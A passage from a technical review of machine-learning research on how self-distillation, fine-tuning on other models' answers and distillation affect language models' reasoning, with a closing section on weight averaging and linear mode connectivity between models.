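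The loss depended on the token limit. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better, because they finished sooner. At 32,000 tokens or more, they only matched the originals or fell behind. A test with a short limit would have made the training look harmless or even useful.

Training cut off the models' attempts at 4,096 tokens, which might have taught them to give up early. Kaur and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher under the same limit. The student's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher was not given the solution and fell to 35.0% when it was, so the short limit alone does not explain the damage. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

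A teacher with the solution may not guide the student well after the student has made a mistake. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a test with about 150 partial traces that already contained an error. For each trace, either the student or a copy of it that saw the solution chose how to continue. The informed copy's choices raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion weights. At 4 and 8 billion weights, the changes were +0.7 and −1.2 points, too small to be reliable.

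### Where the method helps

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Hübotter and colleagues in which self-distillation beat reinforcement learning on chemistry and other science questions, software tool use, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The self-distilled models' answers were also shorter and contained fewer words expressing doubt.

Self-distillation has also succeeded in mathematics. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) reports that it matched GRPO on competition problems while using far fewer tokens. The teacher had its long reasoning mode on and the student had it off, so the teacher was more like a stronger model than a copy of the student. When Kim and colleagues used this setup on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then declined. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that results improved with the full solution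 in two settings and got worse in one.

A related method shortens traces without showing the teacher any solution. In *CRISP* (2026), first titled *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, the teacher is a copy of the model instructed to be concise. The table shows results with the stronger of two such instructions.

| Model | Tokens saved on MATH-500 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
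|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 95.7% → 95.7% | 76.2% → 72.9% | 70.4% → 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56% | 93.0% → 96.3% | 75.0% → 73.8% | 69.2% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek Llama student, 8B | 32% | 71.3% → 82.1% | 33.3% → 39.2% | 25.0% → 27.1% |

Qwen3-8B wrote less than half as much on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy, but it lost 11.6 points on AIME 2025. The unchanged MATH-500 score concealed a loss on harder problems, although the teacher was not given an answer. A gentler instruction not to shorten difficult solutions too much reduced the AIME 2025 loss to 4.6 points, but also reduced the cut in length on MATH-500 to 32%. In a longer run with this instruction, accuracy held until traces were about half their original length, then fell first on AIME 2024 and later on MATH-500.

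The DeepSeek student improved on all five of the paper's benchmarks, so shorter traces are not always worse. *CRISP* attributes this to the student having fewer needless steps in which to make errors. If each token has a small, independent chance of introducing an error, fewer tokens mean fewer errors. That assumption leaves out the tokens a model uses to find and correct its errors, which probably matter more on AIME than on MATH-500.

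### The range of problems as an explanation

Kim and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how many different problems the training covers and how closely the test resembles them. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, with a tenth held back for testing. The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation, with some of the tests hidden during training. The mathematics runs covered about 14,000 different problems, and the evaluation used separate competitions. If a model has practised every kind of question on the test, it may have little need to stop and reconsider.

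To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning even on the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 dropped most with the smallest training sets, and even with the full set, the self-distilled model scored lower than before training.

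Given these results, similarity between training and test questions probably hides part of the harm. Using a narrow training set does not make the method safe, since that caused the most damage on new problems. The chemistry student might have become worse at other kinds of question, which the chemistry test could not show.

The experiment is less conclusive about the variety of problems, because it changed how many problems the model saw, not how different they were. With fewer problems, the model also repeats each one more often. A better test would train one model on 500 problems of a single type and another on 500 problems of many types, then evaluate both on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

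The kind of model may also matter. Kaur and colleagues point out that most of the earlier successes came from models without long reasoning, or from tests with short limits. When they trained Qwen3-4B with long reasoning off and tested it with long reasoning on, its average accuracy stayed at 59%, compared with 53% after training with long reasoning on. Both runs used the same problems, so the range of problems cannot explain the difference.

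### Whether doubt words are a cause or a marker

Writing "wait" might lead a model to recover from errors, or the model might write it because it is already about to check something. In the second case, a drop in doubt words would be a result of the model checking less.

Kim and colleagues tried to settle this by penalising the words directly. GRPO gives each token in an attempt a score, which is positive if the attempt did better than average. At every doubt word, the researchers replaced the score A with

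new score = min(A, −0.5)

so that training discouraged the word even in correct attempts. The DeepSeek student's responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This shows that training against the words can cause harm. It doesn't separate the words from the checking, because a penalty on "wait" or "check" also discourages whatever the model does next. Penalising equally common words unrelated to doubt would at least show how much harm comes from the penalty itself.

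In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues intervened without training the models. Blocking nine doubt words during testing lowered accuracy by around 10% in two larger DeepSeek students, which sometimes expressed the doubt in other words. Kim and colleagues also cut off failed attempts by two Qwen base models and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Near the end of an attempt, letting the model try again from the same point without the phrase corrected almost none. The phrase didn't identify the error, so expressing doubt can itself trigger a useful check. But the experiment used only failed attempts, so it could not measure how often the phrase would make a correct attempt fail.

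A model's doubt is also a poor sign of an error. In the same paper, a language-model judge examined corrections that reasoning models made when no error was apparent. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections came when the reasoning was wrong. Such doubt can still be worthwhile if a needless check only adds some text.

Other results suggest that counting doubt words misses much of the damage. Across the five models Kaur and colleagues studied, words linked to backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and words linked to checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35. They think the larger change is at forks, points where several continuations are plausible. Many of these forks have no doubt word. When the teacher saw the full solution, the median share of forks in Qwen3-4B's traces fell from 8.3% to 3.5%. They say this does not establish the cause of the accuracy loss.

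Shorter responses are not a reliable sign either. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell and responses grew longer under ordinary self-distillation. The distilled model in the medical audit made more false claims but hedged about as often as before.

*DemoPSD* (2026) emphasises a different cause: the student learns cues tied to the hidden solution. At some tokens, such as a number in the final answer, the teacher is confident because it has read the solution, not because it is using a method the student could use. This would explain harm at words unrelated to doubt, and it is consistent with how much Lee and colleagues recovered by deleting one line that gave away the answer.

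Suppressed doubt is therefore probably one cause of the losses in long mathematical traces, but not the only one. When Kim and colleagues asked the informed teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible, its doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but the student still lost much of its accuracy. A more recent method, described in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), estimates the teacher's shortcut by giving the teacher the answer without the problem, then removes that part of the signal. Another, in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), limits the teacher's influence at tokens where the student is uncertain.

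## Imitated reasoning style, use of effort and recovery from errors

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at mathematics even when the training text contains no mathematics. In experiments published in 2026, researchers fine-tuned a range of models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests. They then gave each fine-tuned model 200 problems from each of four tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice test answered with a single token; IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions; MATH-500; and a set of olympiad problems.

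Students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some became much worse at MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, which usually need long solutions. Within MATH-500, the losses were larger on harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions in Alpaca made no difference. As with the traces written towards a known answer, multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage.

The loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs, and the tests were too small to rank pairs with similar results. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A loss of a few points on MMLU could also have gone unnoticed.

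### Why another model's answers do harm

The simplest of the four explanations the researchers tested is that students got worse because they copied weak teachers. Llama models, which were poor at mathematics, did tend to harm the students that learned from them. But Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the Qwen models. A line fitted across all teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial decline even when teacher and student were equally good, though the Llama models accounted for most of the fit.

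Another possibility is that training on text to which the student assigns low probability changes its weights in erratic directions. If so, the least probable text should do the most harm, but the researchers found only a weak link between improbability and harm. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher were harder for the student to predict than chat answers, yet training on them did much less damage.

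Fine-tuning might also act like random noise in the weights, which would make the student worse in every context. To test this, the researchers labelled half the training examples "mode A" and used the student's own answers for them, then labelled the other half "mode B" and used the teacher's answers. The student then lost accuracy only when the prompt named mode B. Since the weights were the same in both modes, they must still have contained the original ability. However, training on the student's own answers may have helped preserve that ability, so the test doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves it intact.

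The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it has not learned to use well. They use "style" to mean habits such as how a model divides up a problem, checks its work and sets out its steps. Qwen models normally format their mathematical solutions heavily, with special notation for formulas, but they stopped after training on chat answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rarely uses such formatting.

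Several results fit this account:

- Two Qwen3 models lost less when the researchers trained them with long reasoning off and tested them with it on. The training had never shown them another model's traces.
- When the researchers began a damaged Qwen student's solution with text from the original Qwen, its accuracy rose much faster than that of Llama models given the same help. The text therefore did more than supply part of the solution.
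- Putting examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, and removing them for the test, reduced the loss in some students. The prompt already called for the teacher's style, so the student had less reason to adopt it everywhere. Examples from a different model never helped.

In one control, models trained on their own answers in the voice of a pirate kept nearly all their mathematical ability. This suggests that an unusual tone does little harm, and that the damage from imitating a style comes from deeper habits of reasoning. The researchers did not measure those habits separately.

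### Suppressed and erased ability

The strongest evidence came from reversing the damage. The researchers took students trained on the Llama model's answers and briefly fine-tuned them on chat answers each student had written before that training. This usually restored most of the lost accuracy. A small set of chat answers cannot teach olympiad mathematics, so the first round of training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it.

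Recovery was incomplete in some cases. In these first experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which might make any damage easy to undo. When they repeated the test with all the weights trainable, the Qwen students recovered fully, but a Llama student with 70 billion weights did not. That student also lost accuracy in both modes of the labelling test. Drawing up to 64 samples per olympiad problem narrowed but did not close the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original, and reinforcement learning restored accuracy only in some cases.

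All the students in the main recovery test had learned from the same weak Llama teacher, so the test does not show whether losses caused by stronger teachers are just as reversible. The recovery is better evidence that the students kept their ability than that imitated style caused the losses. The second round of training used the original model's answers, which makes it a form of distillation from that model. Stanton and colleagues found that a student copies its teacher closely when it starts near the teacher's weights, so this training may have moved the whole model back towards its earlier state, not just its style.

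DeepSeek's student models also learned from another model's writing, but they became much better at mathematics. A likely reason for the difference is that their training set contained hundreds of thousands of worked problems in the new style. Training on chat answers changed how a student wrote but gave it no practice at solving hard problems in that style.

### Effort on easy and hard problems

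A student model may learn to write long traces without learning when they are useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the length of models' traces with the time people took on the same problems. The title refers to two Chinese sayings, one about a man who forgot his own walk while copying that of another city's people, and one about a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from.

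The problems covered arithmetic, formal logic, relations between items, and everyday judgements about causes. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, its six students, the instruction-tuned model corresponding to each student, and DeepSeek-V3. For each model they calculated

alignment = correlation between log (tokens used) and log (human response time)

which is high when a model writes most on the problems that people find slowest.

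| Models | Alignment | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Instruction-tuned counterparts | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students were more accurate than their counterparts, but the length of their traces tracked problem difficulty for humans less closely. Their overall distribution of lengths was close to the teacher's. On individual problems, however, the students' lengths correlated with the teacher's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the counterparts, a difference that could be due to chance.

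Hu and colleagues divided each model's average number of tokens by its accuracy. Across the pairs, the student's figure was about 2.44 times its counterpart's. They conclude that each student lengthens its answers by this fixed factor, whatever the difficulty.

A fixed factor can describe those averages, but it cannot hold problem by problem. If a student wrote exactly 2.44 times as much on every problem, then

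log (2.44 × tokens) = log 2.44 + log (tokens)

and adding the same constant to every value leaves a correlation unchanged. Alignment would have stayed at 0.53. Since it fell to 0.34, the students must have lengthened some answers more than others, in a pattern that fits human difficulty less well.

The proposed cause is how each model was trained. In reinforcement learning, long traces persist only if they lead to rewarded answers. Supervised fine-tuning gives equal weight to every token in the teacher's trace, so the student gets no signal about which steps were necessary. The study did not test this by training the same model both ways.

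A model that uses effort poorly may still reason well. Human response times may not show how many steps a language model needs, and other researchers dispute whether trace length reflects real computation at all. Many of the problems were also easy. Every student scored at least 95% on both kinds of arithmetic, where most of the extra text wasted tokens but did not cause errors. A benchmark of hard problems with a tight token limit would better test whether misplaced effort reduces accuracy.

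### Which habits students copy

A trace's length is weak evidence of what it contains. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace as a tree of partial solutions and records the order in which the model visits them. Each move between partial solutions is a calculation, a check of earlier work, or a return to an earlier point to try something else.

One of the paper's examples is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models gave the same answer, (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 24, but their reasoning trees and moves differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the solution and stopped, Grok 3 Mini Beta found it and then checked it, and DeepSeek-R1 explored other combinations first.

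The researchers compared a student with its teacher using two scores, each with a maximum of 1. Tree similarity decreases with the number of nodes that must be added or deleted to turn one tree into the other. Jump similarity compares how often one type of move follows another. The table shows how close a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and DeepSeek's distilled version were to DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Tree similarity | Jump similarity |
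|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.715 → 0.728 | 0.771 → 0.878 |
| Game of 24 | 0.360 → 0.426 | 0.873 → 0.905 |

The student came closer to the teacher on every score, although tree similarity on MATH-500 hardly changed. It explored, checked and backtracked more than the original Qwen model, but the share of its attempted solutions that were correct did not increase. A student like this can still answer more problems correctly because it makes more attempts within one trace.

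Zeng and colleagues saw a similar pattern without training the models. As they added more of DeepSeek-R1's traces to the prompts of two ordinary language models, the models' sequences of moves became steadily more like DeepSeek-R1's. Neither the structure of their solutions nor their accuracy changed consistently. Checking and backtracking therefore seem easier to copy than a good way of dividing up a problem.

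These scores, like the comparison of step types by Matos and colleagues, do not show whether a step is correct. The trees also come from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and human reviewers judged only about 80% of its trees for MATH-500 traces correct on the first try.

The results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues. A student can learn to check and backtrack about as often as its teacher, yet do so on the wrong problems. Higher average tree similarity doesn't rule this out, because DeepSeek-R1 builds large trees, and a student that builds larger trees on every problem will usually match them more closely.

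### Learning from traces with wrong answers

If a student mainly learns habits, the answers in its training traces should matter less. To test this, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 16 traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained one student on the 22,222 traces that ended in correct answers and another on the 25,778 that ended in wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

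| Student | Before | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across all the main runs, students trained on wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The pattern held with a different teacher, with longer traces and with science questions. After training on wrong traces, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on the training problems themselves, compared with 23.3 after training on correct traces, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

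Many traces with wrong answers contain mostly sound reasoning. One problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on to 2008/2004. The correct trace cancels each numerator with the next denominator and gets 502. The wrong trace starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2, but it uses the same method, so a student model can learn the method from either trace.

New problems and new facts also mattered less than expected. When the total number of traces was roughly constant, 500 problems with many solutions each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with a few each. Two larger Qwen models improved about as much when trained only on problems they had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into long, structured solutions.

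The evidence is strongest for small models that start with low scores, and much of their gain could come from just learning to write a complete solution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only student that already had instruction training, lost the most from wrong traces. Wrong traces come more often from hard problems, so the two training sets also differed in difficulty, and practice on harder problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors. The researchers add that traces with contradictory or irrelevant reasoning might do more harm than these near misses.

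They measured only final answers, so their students could have learned to write more false steps without any change in score. Bhambri and colleagues saw this in students trained on deliberately false traces. The usual filter, which keeps only traces with correct answers, looks weak. Removing traces with wrong answers brought little benefit here, and Lee and colleagues found that correct traces written towards a known answer still did harm.

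How a student learns these habits depends partly on the loss. Standard fine-tuning reduces −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. Some developers reduce −p instead. The two training signals are related by

slope of −log p = (1/p) × slope of −p

so the standard loss pushes 100 times as hard on a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01. On short solutions of about 426 tokens, the −p loss was better, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average from 19.9% to 33.9%. On traces of about 9,000 tokens, the order reversed. The model scored 46.4% after standard training and 17.0% after training with −p, and its responses averaged about 29,000 tokens instead of 14,000.

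Yu and colleagues suggest that long traces contain more turning points that are hard for a student to predict, such as decisions to backtrack or stop, and that the −p loss trains the student too weakly on them. The very long responses fit this explanation, but Yu and colleagues did not check which tokens the students had failed to learn.

### Recovery after a distraction

A student model may have learned to backtrack but not to detect when it needs to. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open reasoning models on 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They cut off a model's trace at one of five points, added the opening fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different problem, and let the model continue.

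The models then solved only 74.9% of the problems on average. Individual results ranged from 29.3% to 98.4% and had little connection with benchmark scores. The table shows results for eight of the models. The last two columns cover only cases where the distraction came at the start. For the final column, the researchers kept the first paragraph of the model's original trace and placed the distraction after it.

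| Model | Benchmark average | Recovery, all points | Recovery, start | First paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen student, 1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek Qwen student, 32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
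| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark average of the 15 models but the second-lowest recovery rate, so high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller distilled model, recovered almost every time, which shows that distilled models can be robust.

Distractions at the start did the most damage, although a model has usually done no real work by then. Its first paragraph mostly restates the question. Keeping that paragraph raised the average recovery rate in 12 of the 15 models, which suggests that the restatement helps a model stay on the right problem. The original question remained in the prompt throughout, so the affected models were following their recent text rather than the question.

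The test measures whether a model can recover from irrelevant text, which only requires noticing the change of subject. It does not measure the separate skill of finding a false step in a solution to the right problem. The comparison between models is also uneven. Each distraction was a fixed share of a trace the model itself had written, so models that write longer traces had more irrelevant text to overcome.

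### What students inherit from a teacher

Li and Goyal then trained their own students to test whether the choice of teacher affects recovery. They used AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B as teachers and kept only correct traces from each. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

Students of all three teachers reached similar scores on MATH-500, but after 300 training steps the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others. A repeat with 7-billion-weight students showed the same pattern at every stage of training. Because the training answers were all correct and the students' scores were similar, neither the usual data filter nor the benchmark would have revealed the weakness. This is one of the clearest cases of hidden degradation passed from teacher to student, although the researchers matched average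 scores and not individual answers.

The study did not identify which feature of the correct traces passed on the weakness. Correct traces may differ in how often they contain an error followed by a recovery, and a student model trained on few recoveries has little to imitate. Counting these recoveries in the three training sets would be a simple check.

Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the weaker students' recovery rates by 15.3 to 28.9 points and their benchmark scores by 5.4 to 7.6 points, which closed the gap with the students of the other teachers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it rewards a model for recovering after it goes wrong. But AM-Thinking-32B itself had gone through reinforcement learning after distillation, so such training does not always produce a robust model.

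The amount of data also affected how well benchmark scores predicted recovery. LIMO-32B, the worst model in the test, was trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples. When Li and Goyal trained students on 600 to 800 examples, recovery rates varied greatly between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores. They varied much less for students trained on about 8,000 examples. With a small dataset, a developer who picks a checkpoint by its benchmark score could therefore get either a robust model or a fragile one.

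Models also made poor use of correct help. Li and Goyal gave ten models the beginning of a stronger model's correct trace on problems that each model had solved in at most one of eight attempts. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all ten. Models solved 20% to 35% of the problems in their own hard sets, but 18.6% of the partial traces already contained the answer, and some models still moved away from it.

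Training on a teacher's complete traces did not make the student good at continuing that teacher's text, and text from its own teacher did not reliably help it more than text from another model. Qwen3-1.7B solved 25.6% of its hard problems when it continued text from Qwen3-235B, one of its teachers, and 33.4% when it continued text from DeepSeek-R1.

### Long chains of simple deductions

A model can also go wrong without outside interruption if small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "if X then Y" and "if Y then Z", with random strings in place of X, Y and Z. Given the first item, the model had to say whether the last one was true. Each model received 20 problems at each chain length, up to 128 steps.

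At 128 steps, most models made at most one error. DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight Llama student was the least accurate, solving 14 of 20 problems, while the instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size solved all 20. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 48% to 86% for the student and 84% to 100% for the instruction-tuned model, so the student is probably less accurate, but the size of the gap is very uncertain. DeepSeek's 14-billion-weight student solved 17 and its 7-billion-weight Qwen student solved 19, which is even weaker evidence of a loss.

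Irrelevant rules lowered the accuracy of some of the same models. With a chain of only four steps, the 14-billion-weight student fell to 65% when the prompt contained 64 irrelevant rules. The 8-billion-weight Llama student fell to 80% with 128. The researchers stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%, so they did not compare every model at every setting.

The distilled models did better when the rules contradicted each other. These problems contained both a chain implying that an intermediate item was true and a statement that it was false. The expected answer was "Indeterminate", which the 8-billion-parameter Llama student gave in 72.5% of cases (interval 57% to 84%) and the instruction-tuned Llama model never gave. The student did better when the contradiction came at the end of the rules (90%) than at the beginning (55%).

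The students may have this advantage because they learned the habit of checking from their teachers, but the test also favoured them. Islam and colleagues allowed reasoning models thousands of tokens for an answer but instruction-tuned models only 128, which left little room to work through the rules. The prompt also did not explain that "Indeterminate" was the right response to a contradiction, so some models may have noticed the conflict and still answered "True".

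## Why two good models can have a bad average

Averaging the weights of two accurate models can produce a useless model, even when the two always give the same output. Merging can therefore fail even though it involves no further training and so can't teach a model bad behavior.

### Identical outputs, useless average

The two-unit network for absolute values has already shown this: swapping its units leaves its output unchanged, but the average of the two versions always outputs 0. A similar network shows what happens to unequal blends. It subtracts its second unit from its first:

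relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

Here relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights. Swapping the units reverses the sign of all four weights, but the output is still x.

The output shrinks gradually as the blend gets closer to equal shares. If a share λ of the blend comes from the swapped network and the rest from the original, the output is (1 − 2λ)²x, which is 0.64x for λ = 0.1, 0.25x for λ = 0.25 and 0 for λ = 0.5.

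Large language models have many more rearrangements of this kind. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several that leave a transformer's output unchanged. A developer can reorder the attention heads in a layer or the units in an MLP. Within a head, they can also multiply one weight matrix by any invertible matrix if they adjust a second weight matrix to cancel the change. A model therefore has infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

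Models fine-tuned from the same base usually don't have this problem because each unit stays close to its original role. Suppose two models are fine-tuned from the unswapped network above. Every weight grows to size 1.1 in one model and shrinks to size 0.9 in the other, so the models output 1.21x and 0.81x. Averaging their weights gives a network with weights of size 1 that outputs x, which is close to the midpoint of 1.01x.

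Two models that share only their random starting weights can still have a bad average. *Model Merging* (2026) describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained copies of an image network on the same data in different random orders. The copies reliably ended up in a region where averaging was safe only if they had shared an early part of training. A pretrained base model is normally well past that stage. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averages of separately trained networks also improved as the networks became wider, and eventually matched the originals without any reordering of units.

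### The loss barrier

Researchers test whether two models can be averaged by measuring the loss, or error, of blends between them. With A and B for the two sets of weights and L for the loss,

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. "Mode" here means a trained solution with low loss, not a kind of output. *BUMP* (2026) adds the condition that A and B have about the same loss to begin with.

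On the inputs 1 and −1, the two networks that output x each have a squared error of 0 and their average has a squared error of 1, so the loss barrier is 1.

The distance between the models limits how high the barrier can be. Suppose A and B have equal loss and are a distance d apart. If M is the most sharply that the loss curves downward anywhere on the line between them, then

barrier ≤ M × d² ÷ 8

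so halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter. Song and Zheng make the same general point about models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, which are usually much closer together than models trained separately.

When there is a loss barrier on the straight line between two models, a curved path of low loss often still connects them. That path doesn't help with merging, because the average lies on the straight line.

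### Text classifiers that learned different rules

Early studies of image classifiers suggested that models fine-tuned from one base would have no barrier between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found exceptions in text classifiers. They studied many fine-tuned versions of BERT that differed only in random choices, such as the order of the training examples. There were three tasks:

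- MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing.
- CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical.

Each task also had a diagnostic set to show how a model reaches its answers. For MNLI this was HANS, which contains pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. PAWS-QQP similarly uses questions with reordered words, and the CoLA diagnostic set takes sentences from linguistics papers that the training data did not cover.

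The researchers grouped the models by the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models. This is a stricter measure than the ordinary barrier. If the loss along a line runs 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.3, the height of the bump between the two low points.

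On each task the models fell into two groups, and gaps were low within a group and higher between groups. The table gives each group's average scores.

| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS (shared words), accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA from other papers, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

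F1 combines the share of matching questions that a model finds with the share of its predicted matches that are correct. The CoLA score is a correlation between predictions and correct labels, where 0 is no better than guessing.

The MNLI groups differed by half a point on the ordinary test and by about 20 points on HANS. Both groups did worse than guessing on HANS, so neither reliably understood sentences. Models in the larger group tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. Such a model would conclude from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked. This shortcut requires some knowledge of sentence structure, while the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

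Blends of models from the two different MNLI groups had a higher loss on ordinary MNLI questions, and those on the loss barrier were also less accurate. Blends of two models that both relied on word overlap had a lower loss on HANS than either model, but they were not always more accurate.

Swapped units probably don't explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues ran an algorithm that looks for a better arrangement of units within each attention head, and it left the units where they were. Training longer did not remove the division between the two groups. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, but models well inside either group moved deeper into it.

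The evidence that the rules caused the barriers is weaker. On QQP, ordinary scores separated the groups more clearly than PAWS-QQP scores did, so the barrier may partly reflect general quality. On CoLA, the smaller group contained only one of the 48 models. Plain distance between the weights also predicted the diagnostic scores well, and a greater distance allows a higher barrier whatever rules the models use.

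The grouping also depended on how the models were trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. Training BERT's final layer alone before the rest of the network also largely removed the groups.

### Image classifiers trained to use different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled what their models learned. They added a small box to each image in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, so that the box's position indicated the class. They trained some networks on these images and others on the originals. Moving the boxes at random sharply reduced the accuracy of the networks trained with boxes but did not affect the others.

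The researchers found no low-loss straight line between the two kinds of network, even after reordering the units to match. They easily found curved paths along which the loss on ordinary images stayed low while the networks' reliance on the box changed. A curved path can therefore join two solutions that work differently.

One claim is that if two models have a barrier that no rearrangement of units or weights can remove, they use different mechanisms. But models without a barrier can also use different mechanisms. Suppose two features, u and v, are always equal in the test data, and one model outputs u while the other outputs v. If each model uses a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1, averaging their weights gives a model that outputs ½u + ½v, which is correct whenever u = v, so there is no barrier. The two original models' outputs differ only on data where u and v differ.

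Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by which changes to an input the model does not respond to. This definition works for shortcuts such as the box, but it can miss the difference between two models that respond to the same information and process it differently.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues give an example of the second kind in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained small transformers on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks placed the numbers around a circle but used two different methods to add them.

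The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between them instead. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. For a candidate answer c to the sum a + b, the two algorithms give the scores

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

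where w sets how far apart the numbers are on the circle. Both scores are normally highest for the correct answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score approaches zero when a and b are almost opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 meet at the centre and so do 2 and 8, so that point cannot show whether the sum is 8 or 10.

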